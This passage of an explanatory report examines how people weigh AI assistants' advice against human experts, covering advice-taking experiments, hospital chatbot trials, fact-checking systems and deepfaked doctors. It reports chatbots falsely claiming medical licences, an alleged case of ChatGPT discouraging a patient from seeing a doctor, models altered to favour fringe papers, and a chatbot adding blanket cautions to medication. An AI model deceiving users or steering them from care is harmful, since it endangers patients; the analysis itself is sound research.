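In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Under the signal detection formulas given earlier, these rates give a d′ of about 0.44 and a c of −0.55. The rates from Berger and colleagues give almost the same d′, 0.43, but a c of +0.63. People were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad, but they tended to accept the chatbot's arguments and to reject the older systems' predictions.

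The table puts both pairs of rates into the formula, for a user who is right 60% of the time alone.

| Source of the switching rates | R₁ | R₀ | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.20 | 68.5% | 53.1% |
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | 0.78 | 0.63 | 77.4% | 36.0% |

A persuasive assistant helps more when it is usually right and does much more damage when it is usually wrong. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the switching rates would probably change with the assistant's accuracy.

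Presenting advice more richly may have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. With a richer display instead of a plainer one, people followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, but also 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%. Their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% only because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right on 25% of trials and people had behaved the same way, the richer display would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

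### Rewards, feedback and saying "I don't know"

Other experiments suggest that feedback helps only partly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and, in most cases, a chatbot they could consult, which was secretly either accurate or faulty. Participants used it on more than half of the problems. In the first study, the accurate chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with no chatbot, and the faulty one lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

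In the third study, participants earned money for correct answers and got feedback on each answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the work, emphasises that this made them far more likely to overrule wrong advice. The faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

The formula leaves out the option of not answering. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people almost stopped using that option when they had access to an AI, although its advice was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without the AI admitted ignorance 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With the AI, these figures were 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures only to 8% and 16%.

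This matters for recordings that nobody can verify, where the best conclusion is often that the question is still open. The man might have reached that conclusion about Dr Hale by himself, then abandoned it because an assistant gave him an answer.

### Evidence and explanations

Showing people the evidence may help them judge advice when they get no feedback. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked. For each claim, participants saw a small language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the model's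 verdict or do more research.

Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 1.0, more than twice the figure from the switching studies. However, choosing to do more research is a milder step than rejecting a verdict. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants used 58% of verdicts when the verdict was explained, 52% when the uncertainty was explained and 54% when neither was.

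Participants did use the model's verdicts more often when its stated certainty was high (63%, against 47% for the others). They shouldn't have, because the researchers had chosen claims on which the model was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. A stated percentage helps people rely on an assistant appropriately only if the assistant is right more often when the percentage is higher.

About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on them. Having the text on the same page probably made checking easier, and participants may also have thought fact-checking needed more care than ordinary questions. Explanations may have reduced checking, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups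 that had them.

Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so they can't show that the evidence caused the better discrimination. They also removed the sources' names, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. Relying on statistics would be a weakness with a faked expert, because a seller can put invented ones on a page as easily as in a video.

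### Why feedback is rare

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people seldom learn whether an assistant was right. People ask about things they don't know, so they can't spot the errors. The outcome may come late, have many possible causes, or never show whether the answer was correct.

Health claims often have all of these problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100 people like the man has a stroke in a given year if they take his tablets, and two in 100 do if they don't. If he swaps his tablets for Dr Hale's supplement and has no stroke that year, he may conclude that the assistant was right to call it effective. But he had a 98% chance of avoiding a stroke even if the supplement did nothing, compared with 99% on the tablets, so he learns almost nothing from a year without one. He could get quicker feedback by measuring his blood pressure at home, though the readings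 vary from day to day. If the supplement were supposed to prevent dementia, he would have nothing to measure.

Scientific claims can be even harder to check. Someone who asks whether a physicist's account of a new particle is correct will probably never see anything in daily life that depends on the answer.

Feedback about whether a recording is genuine is also scarce, and it is skewed because fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations that a recording is real. A user who learned only from their work would hear about some fakes the assistant had accepted, but almost no genuine recordings it had rejected. The user might decide that the assistant is too trusting and become more suspicious of its confirmations, even if it more often made the mistake of doubting real doctors.

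### What could stand in for feedback

People can judge an assistant by how often it disagrees with them only if they already know a good deal. If each question has two possible answers and errors are independent, a person who is right with probability p and an assistant that is right with probability q will disagree on a share p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q of questions.

| User's own accuracy | Disagreements if the assistant is right 80% of the time | Disagreements if it is right 20% of the time |
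|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 74% |

Somebody who is guessing disagrees equally often with a good assistant and a bad one. Somebody who is right 60% of the time disagrees more often with the bad one, but the difference is too small to notice over a few questions. This may be one reason the students learned so little without feedback, since they started out right about half the time. The researchers also made the model disagree on exactly half of the first four questions, so the rate of disagreement on those questions gave the students no clue about the model's accuracy.

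A user can get around the problem by asking questions they already know the answers to. The man could send the assistant a recording of his own doctor that he watched her make, and a fake that he made himself with a free tool. Fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed would be a poor test, because the assistant could find the fact check. His results would apply only to similar recordings. He would also have to know the answers rather than just feel confident about them, because 45% of the answers that Jones and colleagues' participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

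Other people's tests could replace some of his own. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. A published error rate could therefore change how much he relies on an assistant, but a single overall rate would mislead him because it would combine errors on health questions with errors on fake videos.

He could also ask a second person. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations on their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people AI advice in every case. The tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who at first disagreed with correct advice switched to it. But the tie-breaker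 rejected a wrong AI only 47% of the time, because people and AI tended to find the same cases hard. A second assistant that searched the same web pages would probably share even more of the first one's mistakes.

An expert consulted only to settle disagreements can't correct mistakes that a person and an assistant share. Suppose a man is right 60% of the time and his pharmacist 90%, and he asks her only when he and the assistant disagree. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, he would be right about 88% of the time. With one that is right 20% of the time, he would be right about 62% of the time, because he and the assistant would often agree on the wrong answer. He would do better to ask the pharmacist every time, if she had time to answer.

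## Whether assistants support or replace trust in experts

The man with high blood pressure could ask his own doctor, who prescribed his tablets, about Dr Hale's supplement at his next appointment. But if an assistant has already answered the question, he may not ask her, or he may give her answer less weight.

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a supplement. The support hypothesis is that the assistant reports what experts think, names them and refers him to them, and he believes the answer because it reports their view. The replacement hypothesis is that he believes the answer because it came from the assistant, and gives the experts no weight. He could be right about the supplement either way. The difference matters when the assistant is wrong, or when his doctor has information the assistant lacks, such as the result of his last kidney test.

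In 2024, roughly one in six American adults asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research organisation (cited in Chen, Li and colleagues, *Directional AI Advice*, 2026).

### What each hypothesis predicts

In an invented example, the man rates from 0 to 100 how sure he is that he should keep taking his tablets, and starts at 50. If the assistant supports his trust in his doctor, the doctor's opinion moves his rating by 30 points and the assistant's moves it by 10. If the assistant replaces that trust, its opinion moves his rating by 40 points and the doctor's doesn't move it.

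| What he hears | Under support | Under replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both say keep taking them | 90 | 90 |
| Doctor says keep, assistant says stop | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor says stop, assistant says keep | 30 | 90 |
| Both say stop | 10 | 10 |

The hypotheses that assistants support trust in doctors and that they replace it lead to different predictions only when the doctor and the assistant disagree. If a study finds that patients still trust their doctors after an assistant has confirmed the doctors' advice, that result is consistent with both.

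A patient can also have a good reason to give a doctor's opinion less weight. If the assistant took its answer from guidelines that cardiologists wrote, a doctor who follows the same guidelines is not an independent source in Goldman's sense. But if she has examined him and thinks the guidelines don't fit his case, her opinion is new evidence, which he would also ignore if the assistant had replaced his trust in doctors.

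Researchers could also tell people afterwards that the assistant had misreported the experts. If the assistant had supported people's trust in experts, they should then drop its answer, because the experts' view was their reason for believing it. They would keep the answer if the assistant had replaced that trust.

### The same advice from a person and from a machine

Many experiments hold the advice constant and change only who appears to give it. In a German experiment from February 2024, 1,059 people read identical, accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot or a human scientist answering questions online. They rated the scientist more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96), gaps of about a half and a third of a standard deviation, respectively. Participants also saw the scientist as more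 objective, which accounted for most of the scientist's advantage. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would be rated higher, because the machine heuristic implies that people see machines as more objective.

In an earlier experiment with 508 people, the same researchers tested whether a warning about a chatbot's unknown data sources made people more critical of it. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants failed a question about the warning, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

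Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, studied 1,502 American adults in July 2025 and found a similar preference for people. Participants read advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to have children later. A third were told it came from a licensed nurse, a third from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third from ChatGPT.

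| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The ratings of credibility and willingness to follow the advice cover only the questions about eggs and chest discomfort. There, the content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, and others read accurate advice that went against it, such as to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, and the gap was larger for chest discomfort than for eggs. A real cardiologist who says something unexpected may therefore lose credibility no matter who passes it on.

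Participants who already doubt doctors may be the most likely to let an assistant replace one. Landrum and colleagues measured this doubt with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Participants who agreed more strongly rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but not ChatGPT. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the analysis was exploratory.

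These preferences depend on people knowing who is speaking. Landrum and colleagues dropped anyone who failed to identify the source, so the gap they found may be larger than in ordinary reading. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes experiments in which people could not reliably tell a doctor's answers from an AI's. The extra trust came from the label "scientist" or "nurse", which an impostor could also use.

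Assistants could still replace experts. Someone may think more highly of nurses than of chatbots but ask only the chatbot, because it is free and available late at night.

### When an AI gives a second opinion

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Penn State University researchers, came closer to the disagreement test. In it, 135 American adults had an online stress management session with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

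When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor lazier. The university's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links perceived laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is more authoritative. According to the release, disagreement increased uncertainty most among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

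Less trust after a disagreement is not in itself a sign of replacement. If two advisers choose between two options and make mistakes independently, a patient who hears them disagree should be less sure of both. With p as the doctor's accuracy and q as the AI's,

chance that the doctor is right when they disagree = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

For a doctor who is right 90% of the time:

| AI's accuracy | Doctor is right if the AI agrees | Doctor is right if the AI disagrees |
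|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 86% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 32% |

If an 80% accurate AI disagrees with this doctor, a patient's confidence in the doctor should fall from 90% to 69%. A patient whose confidence fell to 20% would have replaced the stronger adviser with the weaker one. The Penn State study can't show whether participants lowered their trust by the right amount, because the accuracy of the doctor's and CareBot's recommendations was unknown. The sample was also small, and the "doctor" was itself an AI, though more than half of the participants saw it as human-like.

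In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the AI is plainly right. In their experiment, 157 people planned a semester's courses with an adviser, who in some versions missed an invalid choice. The adviser then corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked alongside an AI that caught the mistake automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

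Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less. The mistake explained 12% of the variation in general trust and 15% of the variation in willingness to use the adviser again. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it corrected the adviser, though it should have if people shifted their trust to the machine whenever it did better than an expert.

The same team repeated the design in medicine in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026). In this study, 166 people imagined being the patient while they watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. Mistakes again lowered ratings of the technician but barely changed trust in the AI. But participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for checks, and 4.61 when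 the technician used only a reference book.

Here the AI supported trust in the expert, though for a weak reason. The technician's skill was the same in all three versions, so participants had credited the technician for the monitor. A seller could exploit this by adding an "AI-checked" badge to Dr Hale's video. The effect did not appear in the course-planning study, so it may be specific to medicine or to this scenario.

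In both experiments the expert accepted every correction and the AI was never wrong, so participants never had to choose between them. Other studies suggest that patients can react badly to a doctor's use of AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, mentioning that a doctor used AI lowered trust in the doctor and the intention to seek help, and trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that some earlier experiments found a loss of trust when doctors use AI and others found none.

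### What patients do after asking a chatbot

The best evidence about behaviour comes from a month-long experiment that Chen, Li and colleagues began in June 2025 at a large public hospital in China. It covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They randomly chose which patients could use a medical chatbot before their appointment, and 17% of those with access used it.

Patients with access to the chatbot attended appointments, bought prescribed medicines and completed the tests their doctors ordered about as often as patients without access. On these measures, the chatbot did not replace doctors.

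But the chatbot did affect consultations. It attached cautions to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication, 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, while it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Patients may have raised their doubts during the appointment and doctors may have changed the prescription in response, which would explain why patients still bought what their doctors prescribed.

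The survey results suggest that doctors lost some authority. Among patients without access to the chatbot, 90% intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with 84.5% of those with access. If the whole drop came from the 17% who used the chatbot, about a third of users had stopped intending to comply fully. That estimate is probably too high, because only some patients answered the survey and users may have been more likely to answer. Doctors whose patients had access also reported less compliance, although they thought these patients described their symptoms more clearly.

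Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers who want to avoid liability. This caution would help the man if it made him doubt the supplement, but it could harm him if the chatbot listed the side effects of his tablets and he started to doubt the tablets too.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, report more favourable findings from 48 interviews and a survey of 546 people in China. Interviewees described using AI to prepare questions for their doctor and to understand the doctor's reasoning afterwards. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly were more likely to say that it had helped to validate and explain their doctor's diagnosis. Both the higher ratings and this reported help were associated with slightly higher trust in doctors.

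The support hypothesis predicts this result, but the survey was very unlikely to detect replacement. It included only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months, which excludes anyone who had asked an AI instead. An AI that validates a diagnosis also agrees with the doctor, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions about agreement. Causation could also run the other way, if people who trust doctors are more likely to notice agreement.

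People in a weaker position, such as newly diagnosed cancer patients, may still judge chatbots by what their doctor says. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, patients checked chatbots against their physicians and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted. Some clinics are also setting up AI to support doctors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to an AI system called AMIE before seeing their doctor. Fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy, but patients' trust in AI rose after they used it and stayed higher after the doctor's visit.

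The clearest alleged case of an assistant replacing trust in experts comes from a lawsuit described in Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. He entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism. These are allegations, and one case can't show how often this happens. But the hospital experiment could not have detected a case like this, because every patient in it had already booked an appointment.

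### Whether trust through an intermediary can be warranted

Suppose the man defers to cardiologists, but only because an assistant told him what they think. He can't check the assistant's account of the medical literature any more than he could check the cardiologists. Whether his trust is warranted then depends on what he needs to know about the assistant.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems are not proper objects of trust under any familiar philosophical account. It adds that if these systems come to outperform clinicians, they will probably displace the clinicians' authority, and patients will depend on something they can't properly trust. The argument draws on a common distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on a thermometer, but they don't expect goodwill from it or feel betrayed when it breaks.

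This objection is stronger against the claim that assistants replace trust in experts than against the claim that they support it. When a doctor tells a patient what a thermometer reads, the patient trusts the doctor and only relies on the thermometer. The man could likewise rely on an assistant to find out what cardiologists think, and trust the cardiologists. The assistant would have to be accurate, but he wouldn't have to believe it has goodwill.

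Accuracy is the harder problem, because a user may not notice when it fails. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) modified language models to give priority to selected fringe papers on gravitational waves and on the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They compared the models' answers with those of standard models and specialists, and concluded that fringe material can easily influence such models. A lay reader who asked a modified model about gravitational waves would have little means of noticing that its answer relied on fringe work. A reader's trust is not warranted if they would trust a faulty model as readily as a sound one.

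The usual reply to the objection that users can't check an AI assistant is that people have always depended on intermediaries they can't check. A search engine ranks pages by a method users don't see. A journalist decides which scientists to quote, and a family doctor chooses which cardiologist to refer a patient to. If relying on such intermediaries made trust unwarranted, almost nobody outside a field would be warranted in trusting its experts. Hardwig used the same kind of argument to defend deferring to experts themselves.

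The reply shows that trust can be warranted without each user checking the intermediary personally, but not that assistants are as good as the older intermediaries, which come with safeguards that people can use without expertise. A family doctor can lose her licence, and a journalist has a byline, an editor and rivals with a motive to expose mistakes.

People seem to compare sources less when they use an assistant than when they use a search engine, which leaves much of the comparing to them. In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 adults use both Google and generative AI to resolve everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. With the AI, many participants checked whether it had accurately represented the sources it showed them, instead of finding and comparing several sources themselves. Almost none asked it for evidence or why it had chosen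 those sources. This check would catch an invented quotation, but it would not catch a problem if the assistant accurately summarised four copies of the seller's page. *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026) examines whether knowing how generative AI works affects its influence on health decisions, and its title suggests that people who know less about AI rely on it more.

Millions of people who use the same assistant may all get the same mistake. Family doctors make different mistakes, so a patient with a bad doctor may hear better advice from a neighbour with a good one. But an outsider can ask an assistant a thousand questions and publish its error rate, which is hard to do with a family doctor. A published test could therefore give the man the same kind of reason for trust as a medical licence does.

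The two sides therefore disagree more about whether such tests exist for a given task than about principle. Test results also go out of date quickly because companies keep updating their models.

### When a real expert deserves less trust

An assistant that always supported experts would be a poor guide, because real experts can be wrong, biased or speaking outside their field. The fall in prescriptions at the Chinese hospital may reflect justified doubt. Prescriptions fell disproportionately for traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics, which observers have long considered overprescribed in China. Patients with access were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, though this result was only marginally significant. Chen, Li and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed.

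If the real Dr Hale recommends the supplement against strong evidence, an assistant should lower the man's trust in her claim, and probably in her. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of cardiologists are careful and 5% are careless. Careful cardiologists would endorse such a product 2% of the time, and careless ones 60% of the time. After one genuine endorsement, the chance that Dr Hale is careful falls from 95% to about 39%. The share of careful cardiologists is still 95%, so her endorsement gives the man no reason to doubt his own doctor.

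A real dermatologist who talks about blood pressure calls for a smaller adjustment in trust. The assistant could point out that blood pressure is outside the speaker's field, so the opinion deserves about as much weight as that of any other doctor without specialist training in it.

An assistant has to establish that an expert made a statement before it lowers anyone's trust in that expert. If the endorsement came from a clone, the man's opinion of Dr Hale should not change. An assistant that answered only "this cardiologist's advice contradicts the evidence" would be right about the supplement but would damage the reputation of a careful doctor who had never mentioned it.

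## What would make assistants better guides to experts

An assistant needs records it can check to avoid blaming a doctor for a clone's words, and its developers have to decide how it responds when those records don't contain the answer. Researchers, medical bodies and lawmakers have proposed both kinds of improvement. Two of these improvements have been tested in large trials, but neither trial involved impersonated experts.

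### Searching evidence that people have already checked

An assistant that searches the open web may find the seller's page before the hospital's. Developers can reduce that risk by having it search vetted documents instead. Software compares the user's question with each document and passes the few closest matches to the model, which reads them before answering.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The study scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts all six ratings equally. A model scores higher when it finds more of the claims that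 deserve a rating and gives that rating to fewer claims that don't.

The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without help. Versions that reasoned step by step gained only 0.06 on average. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4o did with each kind of help. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives its unaided score as 0.27, and the two search scores are that score plus the reported gains.

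| What GPT-4o could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the claim and who made it | 0.27 |
| Web search | About 0.77 |
| Curated summaries of PolitiFact articles | 0.90 |
| Web search and curated summaries | About 0.93 |

Web search alone gave GPT-4o about four-fifths of the gain it got from the summaries. But Google's models did worse with search than without it, and one of them included a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. So an assistant with search doesn't necessarily use it well.

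The curated scores are less impressive than they look because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right article was among the six closest matches for 98% of claims, so a model could often score well by copying the verdict. The test therefore can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have made it a fairer test of reasoning.

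The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better without help. But most of the claims were old enough to have a fact check, and even a newer model can't look up one that nobody has written. A collection of treatment guidelines and trial reviews would help answer whether the supplement can replace the man's blood pressure tablets, but it would not show whether Dr Hale recorded yesterday's video.

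### A trial of AI-written notes on X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI fact-checker on posts that people were reading at the time. For three months from November 2025, their program wrote notes for X's Community Notes.

X gave the program posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Automatic checks tested each note's links, length and wording before the program submitted it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains that human contributors make the final decision on which notes appear.

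The program wrote 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. More than 42,000 users rated the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Among raters near the political centre, human notes averaged about 0.79 and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. The AI notes' advantage was smaller among raters nearer the political extremes, especially on the right.

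Users who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI's 15.8% of the time and the human's 13.2%. But X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker think arriving later hurt the AI notes, since the program had to wait for users to flag a post and X's scoring marks down notes with few ratings.

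The AI notes had a clear advantage on health and medicine, where good sources are plentiful, but little or none on AI-generated content. Such a program may therefore be good at explaining why a supplement can't replace tablets, but no better than volunteers at recognising an AI-generated impersonation of a cardiologist. Li and Bakker suggest giving it reverse image search and a detector for Google's watermark.

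Raters were also more likely to mark the AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They judged whether a note was helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it was correct. Since every post had already attracted complaints, the trial provides little evidence about how well the program would defend a genuine doctor whom commenters had accused of being a fake.

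### Looking up the speaker

In June 2026 the Pennsylvania news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten companion and role-playing chatbots by describing invented symptoms to them. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five of the sites claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. The state had already sued another company, Character.AI, over similar behaviour. A false licence number can make a claim look credible until somebody looks it up, and an assistant with access to the register could do that in seconds.

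Other records are useful for checking scientists, most of whom have no medical licence. ORCID gives researchers a permanent identifier and a public page listing their jobs and papers. Anyone can open an ORCID record, so the team behind bixonimania could have made one for Lazljiv Izgubljenovic. An entry that a university added is much better evidence than one the researcher typed in.

| Record | What a match proves | What it leaves open | Genuine experts it can miss |
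|---|---|---|---|
| Medical register | A doctor of that name holds a licence | Whether that doctor is the person on screen | Scientists, doctors licensed abroad, people who have changed their name |
| ORCID | Somebody opened a record in that name | Whether entries the owner typed in are true | Doctors who don't publish research |
| University or hospital staff page | The institution lists that person | Whether the page is current and whether the person said these words | Independent, retired and newly hired experts |

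A clone of a real doctor passes these checks, so if assistants became good at catching invented doctors, fakers would have more reason to copy real ones. An assistant should therefore say that a match shows only that a cardiologist called Dr Hale exists, not that she made the video.

If a doctor isn't in the register, that is good evidence of a fake, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a search of the register finds nothing for 90% of fake doctors, and also misses 5% of real ones because of spelling, name changes or foreign licences. If one in twenty doctors on a platform is fake, a doctor with no entry has only a 49% chance of being fake.

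### Separate answers, and saying "not established"

If the register does list a Dr Hale, an assistant that answered the man's four questions separately would tell him that she exists and is a cardiologist. It would say it had not established whether she made the recording, because it had found neither the original nor a denial. It could then say firmly that trials don't show the supplement can replace his tablets and that cardiologists advise against stopping them. He would know enough to keep taking the tablets, even though nobody had settled whether the video was real.

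None of the studies discussed here tested answers laid out this way. Accuracy tests can also give developers little reason to produce such answers. For example, DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "Not Enough Information", but left that answer out of the average score because PolitiFact has no matching rating.

In an invented example of what declining to answer could achieve, people send an assistant 1,000 clips of doctors, 100 of which are fake. The assistant looks for evidence about each clip.

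| What the assistant finds | Genuine clips | Fake clips |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the clip is genuine | 450 | 5 |
| Evidence that the clip is fake | 9 | 40 |
| Too little evidence either way | 441 | 55 |

The assistant's developers have to choose what it does with the 496 unsettled clips. I assume that people believe a firm verdict, and that when the assistant answers "not established" they judge the clip themselves as accurately as the 2026 players of Müller and Choong's audio game, who accepted 64% of genuine clips and 29% of fakes.

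| What it answers about unsettled clips | Genuine doctors doubted | Fakes believed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 450 | 5 | 455 |
| "Not established" | 168 | 21 | 189 |
| "Genuine" | 9 | 60 | 69 |

The assistant that calls every unsettled clip fake catches 95 of the 100 fakes, but 83% of the 545 clips it calls fake are genuine. It would tell people that half of the genuine doctors were frauds or did not exist. The assistant that says "not established" cuts the number of doubted doctors by almost two-thirds, but 16 more fakes are believed.

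Calling every unsettled case genuine produces the fewest mistakes, because fakes are rare in this example. But that is a poor choice if believing a fake cure does much more harm than ignoring good advice. On these figures, "not established" does the least harm when believing a fake is about 4 to 18 times as bad as doubting a genuine doctor. Below that range "genuine" does less harm, and above it "fake" does.

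The best answer also depends on where the clip came from. When more than about two-thirds of unsettled clips are fake, calling them fake makes fewer mistakes than saying "not established", assuming both errors are equally bad. The share of fakes was higher than that among the popular Korean health videos with an apparent expert. An assistant could reasonably be more suspicious of a clip from that kind of anonymous channel than of one on a hospital's website, as long as it said the channel was the reason.

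People may rely less on their own judgement than the example assumes. In He and colleagues' study, an "unverifiable" verdict sometimes lowered trust in true headlines. But even if a "not established" verdict led people to doubt 60% of the unsettled genuine clips, they would doubt 274 genuine doctors in total, still far fewer than 450.

### What hospitals, universities and platforms could publish

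An assistant can leave fewer clips unsettled only if someone publishes evidence it can find. A denial is the quickest evidence to publish. CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026) describes how the Belgian university hospital UZ Gent warned the public after fake videos showed its doctors, including Professor Piet Hoebeke, endorsing products. (CaraComp sells face-comparison software.) A relative of one of the doctors believed one of the fakes.

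Genuine doctors would also benefit if hospitals quickly denied fake videos of their staff, because the lack of a denial would then be evidence that a video is genuine. It is very weak evidence while fact-checkers expose few fakes. But if hospitals denied 80% of fakes within a day, finding no denial after that would multiply the odds that a video is genuine by 5 (1/0.2), which would move a viewer from even odds to 83%. This would only work for hospitals that denied fakes consistently, and assistants would have to know which hospitals did.

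A hospital might falsely claim that an embarrassing recording is fake. Publishing the original footage is more convincing than a denial because anyone can compare it with the clip. Hospitals and universities could put signed copies of their talks online with transcripts, so that assistants could confirm genuine clips and expose altered ones. A transcript of Taylor-Robinson's conference talk would have quickly shown that he never mentioned menopause.

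Platforms hold evidence that nobody else has, such as who paid for an advertisement and when, but doctors often struggle to report fakes. In May 2026 a fake Facebook advertisement showed the New Zealand eye surgeon Divya Perumal telling a well-known television journalist that she had a treatment for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), Perumal contacted the police, the national online safety agency and her professional bodies, but she could not report the advertisement to Meta, Facebook's owner, because its form asked for the address of a post and the advertisement had none. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reports that Canadian doctors also have no clear way to get fakes removed.

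### The American Medical Association's framework

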